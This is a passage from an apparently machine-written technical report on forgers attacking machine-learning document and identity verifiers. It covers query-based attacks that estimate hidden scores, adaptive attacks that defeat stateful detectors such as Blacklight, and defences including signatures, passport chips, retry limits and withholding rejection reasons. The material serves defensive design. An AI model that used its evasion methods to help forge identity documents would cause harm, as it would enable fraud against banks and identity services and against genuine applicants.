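Their theory counts the independent directions in which a small alteration can fool a detector. For one network, the maximum number is about

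*ε*²‖*g*‖² / *γ*²

where *g* is the gradient of the loss and *γ* is the increase in loss needed to change the verdict. With *n* similar networks on separate frequencies, and a rule that rejects an image if any network calls it fake, the number falls by a factor of *n*. If one network had 40 such directions, four would share ten. A search for those directions takes longer, but the theory does not rule out success.

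The rule can wrongly reject many genuine users. If each of four networks wrongly rejected 3% of genuine images, and their errors were independent, the rule would reject 11.5% of genuine images. Majority voting would reduce this figure but would let a forger succeed by fooling fewer networks.

D4 also lost accuracy on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on images of bedrooms and tested it on images of faces, its average precision ranged from 78% to 97%, depending on which generator made the fakes. Adding noise to bedroom images lowered average precision from 93% to 78%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 83%. An attacker who knows that a detector uses frequencies can try to remove the peaks that generators leave in an image's frequency spectrum. Under one such attack, D4 still had an average precision of 92%, probably because each network uses many frequencies besides the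 peaks.

### Hiding or rounding the score

A service can return its verdict without the score. An attacker can then estimate the score by submitting slightly altered copies of an image and counting how many receive each label. NES uses 50 copies per estimate by default. If half of all such copies would pass, the estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested NES with and without scores on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. The median number of queries was 1,961 with scores and 6,447 without. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the attacks without scores finished within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJump, which was designed to use only labels, had medians of 957 on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet, but these figures are not directly comparable with those for NES because it measures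 the size of a change differently. Hiding scores therefore slows attacks that rely on them but leaves the forger with other methods.

Rounding scores hides less from a forger than returning only a verdict. Scores of 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so the forger cannot tell which version was better. But the forger can use bisection to find each point where the rounded score changes, which gives them intermediate targets that a bare verdict does not. A card that scores 0.31 may be far from acceptance, yet the forger can aim for 0.35, where the reported score changes to 0.4.

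Applicants lose little useful information if the bank hides the score from them, and the bank can still use the score to set thresholds and choose cases for review.

### Adding noise to the answers

Suppose a service adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each score it reports, and two versions of a forgery have true scores that differ by *Δ*. If the forger submits each version *n* times and averages the scores, the difference between the averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice this error, the forger needs

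*n* = 8*σ*² / *Δ*²

queries per version. With true scores of 0.31 and 0.38 and noise of 0.1, this comes to 17 queries for each. Doubling the noise raises it to 66. The defence therefore multiplies the number of queries but sets no limit on what the forger can learn, as the theory of randomised watermark detectors also implies.

If the noise affects only the reported score, the forger can ignore the score and use the verdict. If it also affects the verdict, the verifier will reject some genuine customers. A genuine card with a true score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 would fail 16% of the time with noise of 0.1, and 31% with noise of 0.2.

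The service could prevent averaging by computing the noise from the image and a secret key, so the same file always gets the same answer. But the forger could then get fresh noise by slightly changing a few pixels. If the service made the noise identical for all similar images, it would create another fixed boundary, which the forger could probe like the original.

Some proposed defences give random answers only to suspicious queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, warn that an attacker could recognise such answers from their distribution, and that a random label might give the attacker the desired misclassification without further effort. The second danger is especially serious for a document verifier, because choosing between its two verdicts with equal probability would accept about half of the suspicious forgeries.

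### Remembering past queries

Stateful detection looks for a series of similar queries instead of judging each image separately. The system that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 uses a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the average distance between the new query and those 50 is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it.

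On CIFAR-10, an unmodified Boundary Attack triggered an average of 288 detections before it succeeded, and NES triggered 6,377. If the attacker lost an account with every detection, either attack would need at least 200 accounts. The researchers then disguised the queries with changes of brightness, rotations and other transformations. Their best disguise came from a second network, trained to produce copies that look different to the detector but keep the same label. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average.

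Blacklight, presented the following year, shares one memory across all accounts. It sorts pixel values into bins 50 levels wide, so values of 101 and 148 count as equal. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and, at each position, computes a hash from those values and a secret random value called a salt. A hash is a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a new query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of an earlier query.

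Li and colleagues found that Blacklight usually flagged an attack within two to six queries, but needed 19 to 48 to flag the slower Boundary Attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered a false alarm. They also considered an attacker who knew every setting except the salt. If the operator cleared the memory once a day and the attacker paused after each rejection, the fastest attack would take about three years.

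### How attackers adapted

Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn how the memory works from its rejections. When a system rejects a query for being too similar to an earlier one, the attacker learns something about the minimum distance between acceptable queries. Their method uses bisection to estimate that distance, spaces later queries accordingly and replaces any that the system still rejects.

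The next table shows the results against Blacklight, including the average number of queries per successful attack. None of the unmodified attacks succeeded on either dataset.

| Adapted attack | Answers used | ImageNet success (queries) | Celebrity faces success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| SurFree | Labels | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
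| HopSkipJump | Labels | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

A stricter similarity threshold raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on small photographs, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with a second memory-based defence left attack success rates between 63% and 95%. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that query attacks on malware detectors evaded earlier stateful defences at least 60% of the time in most cases, and that its own system, which was new to attackers, limited evasion to about 18%.

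A document service could make this kind of adaptation harder by giving the same refusal for a suspected forgery and for a query suspiciously similar to an earlier one. The forger would then have to guess which check had failed. But an honest applicant who photographed the same card twice might also be refused without explanation.

### Many accounts and similar cards

A system that stores queries separately for each account can compare a new query only with earlier ones from the same account. The 2019 system needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm, so an attacker who stops at 50 never triggers it. At 50 queries per account, a HopSkipJump attack of 1,752 queries needs 36 accounts. With faster attacks and a test for per-account memory, Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average to defeat the system. If an identity service already limits applicants to five tries,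 the system adds no protection, because no account reaches 50 queries.

A shared memory can link queries from different accounts, but it also compares each applicant's image with everyone else's. If two unrelated genuine images had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a new genuine applicant would have a 9.5% chance of matching at least one of 100,000 stored images. Genuine licences share a layout, background and typeface, so they are probably more likely to match each other than everyday photographs are.

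Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that similarity among genuine images limits detection. In their model, the attacker adds random noise *δ* to an image, and the detection rate is at most

P( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K_U*/*K_L*) × *M* / (1 − *α*) )

where *M* is the average distance between two genuine images and *α* is the chance that the memory treats two genuine images as similar. *K_U* and *K_L* are the largest and smallest factors by which the memory's measurements stretch the distance between images. The more alike the genuine images are, the smaller *M* becomes and the less noise an attacker needs to avoid detection.

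For documents, this limit is probably too loose to matter much. Suppose two aligned licences differ by 100 levels in 10% of their pixel values and are otherwise identical. Their root-mean-square difference is about 32 levels per value. If *K_U* equals *K_L* and *α* is close to zero, the theorem hardly restricts detection until the attacker's noise reaches about 32 levels. Noise that strong would be plainly visible. False matches in a large shared memory are a more immediate problem.

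Two photographs of the same card differ in angle, lighting and position, so their pixel hashes may not match. A memory that ignored these differences would recognise a forger's repeated attempts, but also an honest applicant's second photograph.

### Stateful detection in 2026

Two studies from 2026 reached different results. In January, Liu and colleagues tested a version of DPAttack that varies its changes at random, and Blacklight detected none of its attacks.

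*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a stronger detector with two stages. The first finds groups of similar queries, using coarser bins than Blacklight and random rounding that an attacker cannot predict. The second examines the order of the scores. In a series of similar but harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, one score should be little help in predicting the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction.

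The researchers compared the two systems on 100 series of 50 camera stills. Blacklight, with its ImageNet settings, flagged 96 of them and 18 of 100 series of unrelated photographs. The new detector flagged none of these and caught all 100 attacks. When the researchers hid attacks among thousands of other images, the new detector's false-alarm rate on ImageNet averaged 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight.

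Lee and colleagues also tried Feng and colleagues' method against the first stage. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries, whereas they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight. But these two were among the weaker adapted attacks in the 2023 tests on ImageNet. NES, SurFree and the Square Attack all did better against Blacklight, so they would have been a harder test.

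Detection speed is another problem for an identity service. The new detector took about 45 queries on average to recognise an attack on ImageNet, and its second stage needs at least 15 similar queries. DPAttack often needs fewer than 50 queries, so many such attacks could finish before the detector had enough evidence. An honest applicant who follows advice to reduce glare may also produce steadily rising scores, but would be unlikely to submit 15 photographs.

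### Secret models and replaceable keys

Keeping a verifier's weights secret denies forgers white-box access. Chen and colleagues' detector also depends on secrecy. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about its similarity network from each cancelled account, and would probably need thousands of accounts to imitate it.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Keys are short and random, and their owner can replace them after a leak. A verifier's weights make a poor key. They can be hard to keep secret, because vendors may have to install copies for customers or build on published models. They are also harder to replace, because a new model needs training and testing and may share the old one's weaknesses, as the transfer rates of 59% and 74% suggest.

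Blacklight follows the principle more closely. Its salt is a true key, and the operator can change it each time the memory is cleared. Yet Feng and colleagues defeated Blacklight without learning the salt, because they could learn enough from which queries it accepted and rejected. A replaceable key protects a system only if attackers cannot use the system's answers to get around it.

Keeping the weights secret is still worthwhile, because it forces a forger to query the verifier or build a surrogate. But an operator assessing a verifier's security should also test it against attackers who have the weights, since forgers could get them through a leak.

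### Frequent retraining

Retraining moves the boundary of the acceptance region, so it can interrupt a forger's search. If a forger opens ten accounts a day with five tries each, an attack of 1,752 queries takes 35 days, and a monthly update would change the model before the attack finished. The same update would come too late to stop an attack of 20 queries, which takes less than a day.

Some of the forger's work remains useful after an update. The 59% and 74% transfer rates are the shares of attacks on one network that also fooled another with a different design but the same training data. A routine update usually keeps the design and most of the data, so even more attacks might still work afterward. However, targeted attacks transferred only 19% of the time, and none of these tests used documents.

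Retraining is more clearly useful for teaching a verifier about new forgeries. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026) improved seven detectors of tampered documents by training them on more realistic synthetic edits. Its public dataset has about 2.8 million images. The gains were measured on fixed sets of forgeries, so they do not show how the detectors would perform against a forger who adapts.

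Each update also puts genuine customers at risk, because a threshold that suited the old model may reject too many of them under the new one. The operator therefore has to measure both error rates again. If a bank retrains on documents it has accepted, the forgeries it missed will be in the data as genuine examples, and the new model may become more likely to accept similar ones.

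## Signed data, issuer records and limits on feedback in deployment

If the issuer has digitally signed the data on a document, an operator can check the signature instead of judging the document's appearance. The issuer computes the signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check stays secure even if forgers know how it works and test as many forgeries as they like. Passports, some identity cards and a growing number of licences stored on phones have such signatures. Most cheques, invoices and certificates do not, so operators also have to decide how to run checks that depend on appearance.

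### Why a signature check can be public

Cryptographers define a secure signature through a game between an attacker and an issuer who holds a secret key:

1. The attacker receives the public key, *pk*.
2. The attacker chooses any messages and obtains the issuer's valid signature on each.
3. The attacker produces a new message *m* with a signature *σ*, and wins if Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) accepts it.

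A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning, even with what amounts to white-box access to the verifier and genuine signed documents whose contents it chooses. The game needs no limit on how many forgeries the attacker tests, because anyone with *pk* can run Verify in private.

At a common security level, the best known attack for forging a digital signature takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10¹⁹ years on a computer performing a trillion steps a second. Rejections do not shorten the search, because a signature with one wrong digit is rejected just like a random string. A forger therefore cannot gradually improve a poor forgery, as they can when a network returns scores.

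Digital signature verification tests for something that only the holder of the secret key can produce, whereas a learned verifier tests whether an image resembles those of genuine documents, which a forger can manage without knowing any secret.

Nobody has proved that the signature schemes in use achieve their goal of unforgeability. Their security depends on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard.

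### The passport chip, step by step

An electronic passport's chip holds the printed data and the photograph in separate files called data groups. The reader checks them as follows:

1. It opens the connection with details printed in the passport, such as the document number, birth date and expiry date. This prevents strangers from reading a closed passport.
2. It reads the data groups and a signed list that contains a hash of each one.
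3. It computes each hash again and compares it with the list.
4. It checks the signature on the list with the public key of the document signer, the authority's system for signing passports.
5. It checks that the issuing state's root key signed the document signer's certificate.

If a forger changes the birth date in the chip data, its hash no longer matches the list. If the forger also changes the list to match, the signature fails. The forger could sign the new list with a different key, but the issuing state has not certified that key. To check the certification, the operator needs an authentic copy of the state's root certificate. Many states share theirs through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards.

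These steps cannot detect an exact copy, because the signature remains valid when copied with the data. Many chips therefore contain a second secret key that nobody can read. The matching public key is in the signed data. The reader sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to compute the response. A copy without that key cannot respond correctly, and a recorded response is not valid for the next random number.

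In a remote check, the forger controls the phone, so the operator should not rely on the phone's report that the chip passed. TS 119 461, a specification from the European standards body ETSI (2025), covers identity checks for trust services such as electronic signatures. It requires the operator to validate the chip data in an environment the operator controls. The process must also prevent an attacker from injecting chip data saved earlier, and must read the chip again if the session is interrupted. ETSI acknowledges that such injection can be difficult to prevent if the chip has no means of detecting copies.

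NIST exempts cryptographic checks from its 10% ceilings on false acceptances and false rejections. Those ceilings allow for uncertainty in judging a document by its appearance, whereas a signature is either valid or invalid. A genuine passport can still fail the cryptographic check if its chip is damaged or the operator lacks the right certificate.

### QR codes, phones and issuer records

India's Aadhaar identity system puts signed data in a QR code that anyone can check offline. The code contains the holder's name, birth date, address and a small photograph. According to Das and colleagues, a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru showed that a generative model could make highly realistic replicas of Aadhaar cards. Such a replica cannot contain a valid code for an invented person. A forger can copy a genuine code onto a false card, but the signed name and photograph will not match the printed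 ones. The verifier must compare them, because the QR code has no secret key that could prove it is the original.

A mobile driving licence adds this protection. The issuer signs the public key of the holder's phone and a list of hashes, one for each item of data. The phone uses the matching secret key to respond to each new request. Because each item has its own hash, the holder can reveal that they are over 18 without revealing their address. The EU's digital identity wallet applies similar methods to identity data and other credentials, such as diplomas.

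An issuer lookup requires no signature on the document. The operator sends details from the document to the issuer's database, or to a service with access to it, and may receive only a yes or no. NIST's example is a service that checks driving-licence data with US motor-vehicle departments. Banks use the same idea for cheques in positive pay, where a company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued. If the bank's software reads a $401 cheque as $701, as in the laboratory attack, the amount will not match the list.

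| Check | Protection against copies | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Secret key in the chip, on many models | More than 140 countries and territories issue electronic passports |
| Aadhaar QR code | Comparison of the signed photograph with the holder | More than 1.3 billion people have an Aadhaar number |
| Mobile driving licence | Secret key in the phone | About 20 US states and territories offered one by the end of 2025 |
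| EU wallet | Secret key in the phone or other secure hardware | EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026 |
| Issuer lookup | None from the lookup itself | Varies by country and type of document |

A business cannot always use the signature on a document. ETSI notes that some countries restrict access to the chips in national identity cards. Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* reports that the legality of chip reading by private companies varies across the EU, and that Europe has no central registry of identity documents. Das and colleagues consider chips unsuitable for many remote checks, partly because reading them takes special equipment. Most recent smartphones can now read a passport chip, but applicants without such a phone or without a passport still need an alternative.

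EU wallets are also at an early stage. Enrolment had begun by June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. Banks and other private businesses that must verify customers securely have until late 2027 to accept the wallets, so some may not accept them yet.

ETSI warns that an issuer may take days to record a document as lost or stolen, and that many issuers offer no lookup service or restrict access to it. A lookup that compares only text also cannot detect a forgery that combines a real person's details with a different photograph, because the text matches the issuer's record. To detect it, the service has to compare the applicant's face with the issuer's copy of the photograph.

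### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature proves that the issuer signed the data, but not that the person presenting the document is its rightful holder. A thief can present a stolen passport, and an adult can lend a licence to a younger sibling. Face comparison is the main defence against both, but it is weaker when the two people look alike. NIST notes that electronic passports do not let holders confirm their identity to the chip, for example with a PIN, so the operator must link the applicant to the passport in another way.

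In a relay attack, the forger's device forwards the reader's random number to the genuine chip in an accomplice's passport elsewhere, then returns the chip's correct response. The signature, certificates and copy check all pass because the chip is genuine. A strict time limit can expose some relays, but response times over the internet often vary too much for a very short limit.

Fraud at issuance is harder to undo because the issuer signs the false information. Das and colleagues describe compromise at this stage as rare but potentially systemic. It can happen without a corrupt official, since a passport office may accept a face morph from an applicant. ETSI recommends trying to detect morphs when the service has a new photograph of the applicant to compare.

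Wallets can create a similar problem. If someone enrols with a false document, they receive a credential with a valid signature, and every business that accepts the wallet will trust it. Wallet providers therefore need a stricter check than a shop that only wants to confirm a customer's age. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, recommend checking during remote enrolment that the document is genuine, unaltered and in the applicant's possession.

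Forgers can also avoid the signature check by claiming that the chip is broken. If the service then accepts a photograph of the same document on equal terms, the chip adds little security. NIST's guidelines partly address this at their middle level of assurance, where one document with a verified digital signature is enough, but an applicant whose identity document lacks one must provide a second piece of evidence. This makes more work for applicants whose chips really are broken, but it also forces forgers to produce or steal more evidence.

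Many business documents have no signature to check. A payslip, for instance, is often an ordinary PDF that anyone can edit. ETSI recommends accepting digital supporting documents only if the issuer has signed them. For other documents, the operator can contact the employer or bank directly, as long as the contact details do not come from the document.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

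On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use.

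These statements do not show whether any identity documents depend on an affected algorithm. If some do, replacing the signatures will take time. A website can install a new certificate within hours, but a passport may be valid for ten years, and its issuer cannot change the signature on the chip after the passport has been issued. Operators could stop accepting the old signatures, but they would then have to check the holders another way until new passports arrived.

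A successful attack on an issuer's signature would also be more serious than one on a learned verifier. The forger could sign any false data, and every operator that trusted the issuer's key would accept it. Issuer records would help limit the damage, because a forged signature does not create an entry in the issuer's database.

### Where the model runs and who controls the camera

If an appearance check runs on the applicant's phone, a forger can extract the model and test forgeries in private. Running the check on a server prevents this, as long as the weights do not leak. ETSI requires validation to run in an environment the operator controls, which can be a cloud service. The phone can still check for blur and glare, because a forger who extracts that software learns only how to take an acceptable photograph. The disadvantage for applicants is that they have to send images of their documents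 to the server.

In addition to checks for virtual cameras, NIST recommends device attestation, in which hardware in the phone signs a statement about the device or the app. This makes injection harder, but a forger can still hold a printed card in front of an approved phone. Attestation may also exclude applicants with older devices. A kiosk in a bank branch gives the operator control of the camera and the lighting, but applicants have to travel to it.

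For remote checks of physical documents, ETSI requires the applicant to record a video that shows the security features, since it considers a still photograph insufficient. It suggests giving the applicant unpredictable instructions for moving the card. The operator must check at least three security features, at least two of which must change appearance with the viewing angle. ETSI advises operators not to publish which features they check, and to vary the selection so that forgers cannot concentrate on a few.

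A simplified example shows why this selection and the retry policy should be designed together. Suppose a card has ten features and a forger has reproduced seven of them perfectly. If the operator always checks the same three features and the forger got those right, the card passes. If the operator picks three at random, the card's chance of passing is (7 × 6 × 5)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 29%. But with a new random selection on each of five tries, the forger has an 82% chance of passing at least once. To avoid this, the operator can keep the same selection when an applicant tries again.

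### Human review and records of failed attempts

ETSI's standard procedures for remote checks require a trained person to take part in checking a physical document. At the higher of ETSI's two assurance levels, that person must work alongside automated analysis. A fully automated check must use a digital identity document, such as the data in a passport chip.

Reviewers can become another source of feedback if a forger learns which ones are lenient. ETSI recommends assigning cases to them at random. It requires annual training, tools for magnifying details and enough time to judge each document. If the operator compares faces both manually and automatically and the results disagree, ETSI requires the process to end without approval. A forger then has to pass both comparisons, but a mistake in either can cause a genuine applicant to fail.

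An operator needs records of failed checks as well as approvals to detect probing. ETSI requires operators to keep evidence of how they checked an applicant, but whether they keep evidence from failed checks depends on the law and circumstances of each service. Keeping every rejected image for years would create a large store of genuine applicants' documents, since most rejections may be mistakes. One compromise is to keep the images for a short, fixed period and extend it only for cases under investigation.

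NIST requires identity services to notify the organisations that rely on them of suspected and confirmed fraud, and recommends doing so in real time. It also asks those organisations to report back the outcomes of fraud investigations. If a bank discovers a false account months later, its report gives the identity service a reason to look for related attempts while the service still has the records.

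### Limiting retries

ETSI requires a limit on attempts to record a document, after which the process ends in failure, but it does not specify the number. NIST's requirements for checking physical documents contain no such limit, although NIST requires protection against automated attacks and recommends watching for unusual numbers of applications.

How the operator counts attempts matters more than how many it allows. A limit of three per session is useless if the forger can immediately open another session. The table compares several ways of linking attempts.

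| Operator counts attempts by | How a forger could avoid the limit | Who might be wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Account or email address | Open new accounts | Few people |
| Device | Use several phones, or disguise one | Families and library users who share a device |
| Document number | Change the number on the forgery | A victim whose number the forger used |
| Applicant's face | Recruit other people, or defeat the liveness check | Twins and people who look alike |

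An issuer lookup makes the document number more useful for this purpose. If the service looks up the number before it runs the authenticity model, a forger who invents a new number gets no verdict on the card's appearance, so they need a real person's details for each new series of attempts. But the service should not block the real holder permanently, or a forger could lock someone out by submitting bad copies of their licence.

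NIST permits services to search for an applicant's face among existing records, provided that at most one search in 1,000 returns a false positive. At that rate, a service with 100,000 applicants could wrongly link 100 of them to someone else. NIST therefore requires a person to confirm the match before the service refuses to enrol anyone because of it.

### Delaying the verdict and limiting what it unlocks

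Delaying verdicts slows a search in which each attempt depends on the last result. The attack on the face-forgery detector Xception, for example, took a median of 12 queries. If each verdict arrived the next morning, 12 successive queries would take 12 days.

A forger with many accounts can save some of that time. Ten rounds of bisection would take ten days, but the forger can instead submit 31 images spaced evenly along the interval on the first day and another 31 within the remaining section on the second. This gives the same precision in two days, but takes 62 queries instead of ten. A delay therefore works best when extra accounts are also hard to obtain.

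The delay has to apply to approvals as well as rejections. If the service approves documents within a minute and delays only rejections, an applicant who has heard nothing after two minutes knows the document was rejected. Honest customers therefore have to wait too. A bank may accept that for a new account, but a shop checking someone's age probably cannot.

An operator can avoid some of this inconvenience by opening the account at once but restricting what the customer can do with it. Suppose a forged image sells for $15, as on OnlyFake, and 5% of such images pass, so a criminal spends an average of $300 on images for each approved account. If the account allows less than $300 of fraud before the bank checks further, buying images at random loses money. But if the criminal learns from earlier verdicts which images pass nearly every time, the cost of an approved account falls towards $15,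 and the restriction may no longer be enough.

A letter can serve as the further check. NIST allows services to mail a confirmation code to an address they have verified with an authoritative source. It considers this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, because the attacker has to receive mail at every address. Relatives can still intercept the letter, and criminals can have it forwarded.

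### What the official standards require

NIST wrote its guidelines for US government services, though other organisations can adopt them. ETSI's specification applies to providers that claim to follow it. From 19 August 2027, European Commission (2025) rules make ETSI's specification the reference standard for identity checks for qualified certificates, the EU's most strictly regulated kind of electronic certificate. A successor to the specification was still a draft in July 2026, according to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*.

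| Subject | NIST | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Document error rates | At most 10% false acceptances and 10% false rejections in automated checks | No fixed number; the provider sets goals and tests against them |
| Remote capture | Live capture and a check that the document is present | Live video of the document |
| Retries | No limit in the requirements for physical documents | A limit, with the number left to the provider |
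| Reason for failure | Advises against giving specifics | The provider decides |
| Human review | Recommended | Required for physical documents in the standard remote procedures |
| Independent tests | Recommended for document checks; providers must publish their test results | Required every two years for the detection of false or injected face video |

NIST sets stricter limits for faces. Systems that compare an applicant with a photograph may wrongly match at most one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one in 100. Detectors of masks, photographs and other physical imitations must let through fewer than 7% of impostors. The 7% limit is the closest equivalent to the 10% ceiling for documents, because both apply to deliberate attacks.

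ETSI says it sets no numerical limit for detecting false faces because technology improves quickly and would soon make a fixed limit out of date. But customers may find it hard to compare providers that set their own goals. Neither approach measures how often a forger succeeds after revising a card in response to rejections. NIST recommends exercises in which testers act as attackers, and ETSI requires providers to plan for attackers with moderate or high ability, but neither organization uses these to define an error rate for documents.

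CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (TS 18099, 2024) is the main European standard on injection attacks, which insert false biometric data, such as a video of a face, between the camera and the software that analyses it. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains that attackers have a reason to bypass the camera because good detectors easily recognise a false video shown on a screen.

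The standard gives guidance on detecting such attacks and planning a test. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* adds that the tests also measure whether systems correctly classify genuine users. This matters because a detector could block every injection by rejecting everyone. A separate international standard covers attacks in front of the camera.

ETSI requires an accredited laboratory to test providers against TS 18099 before the end of 2026. ETSI's basic assurance level requires the standard's second level of testing, and its extended level requires the third. According to Biometric Update, issuing credentials to EU wallets requires the extended level.

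These tests concern faces and other biometric data. ETSI suggests that providers build on the same methods to detect injected videos of documents, but a certificate for face injection does not show how well a product detects an injected image of a card. TS 18099 is provisional, with an initial validity of three years. An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development in July 2026 and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

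### What to tell a rejected applicant

NIST advises services to tell unsuccessful applicants how to resolve the problem, but not exactly why they failed. For example, it advises against telling an applicant that a Social Security number does not match the one on record. Such a message would help someone with stolen data to correct it.

Reporting which fields are wrong can greatly shorten a criminal's search. Suppose a criminal knows a person's name and year of birth but not the day and month of birth or the last four digits of their licence number. There are 365 possible dates and 10,000 possible endings. If the service reports which fields are wrong, the criminal can test a date and an ending together and will find both within 10,000 applications. If it reports only that the details do not match, the search could take 3.65 million applications.

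Giving reasons for rejections also reveals more about an appearance check, because the forger learns which part of the card to change next. If a service that rejects 95% of submissions gave one of eight equally likely reasons for each rejection, the average information in an answer would rise from 0.29 bits to about 3.1 bits.

But secrecy does serious harm to genuine applicants, who make up most of the people rejected in the earlier bank example. Someone whose licence is scratched cannot tell whether to clean the camera, order a new card or visit a branch. If the cause is a mistake in a government database, a new photograph will not help, and the person needs to know whom to ask for a correction. Secrecy also makes it harder to discover that a verifier treats one country's cards unfairly, because each applicant knows only that they failed.

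Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicants can generally contest a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and demand human involvement. They can also request meaningful information about the logic behind it. In one Austrian case, a mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be adequate. If the company believed that some of this information was a trade secret, it had to give it to a court or data-protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

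The ruling concerned credit, and whether it covers a rejected document depends on how automated the decision was and what the person lost. It suggests, though, that an operator cannot refuse every explanation just because a forger might learn from it. An explanation of the procedure need not include a score, a threshold or a map of suspicious pixels.

ETSI lets the provider either give the specific reason for a failure or say only that the process failed. However, it requires instructions for repeating the recording when poor light, reflections or blur make the video unusable. If the quality check comes before the authenticity check, a forger can't learn from these instructions whether the card looked genuine.

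For other failures, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained to handle cases that the normal process cannot resolve. If a service offers a referee to someone who failed a fraud check, it must give the referee a summary of the results. The referee can ask for other evidence and correct a mistake without showing the applicant how the detector works. NIST also requires a complaints process that is easy to find and use.

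This arrangement gives a genuine applicant a way to succeed, but not always a full explanation. It also depends on having enough reviewers. If a service with 2,970 mistaken rejections spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take 990 hours. If the operator leaves those applicants waiting for weeks, they bear most of the burden of keeping the detector's workings secret.
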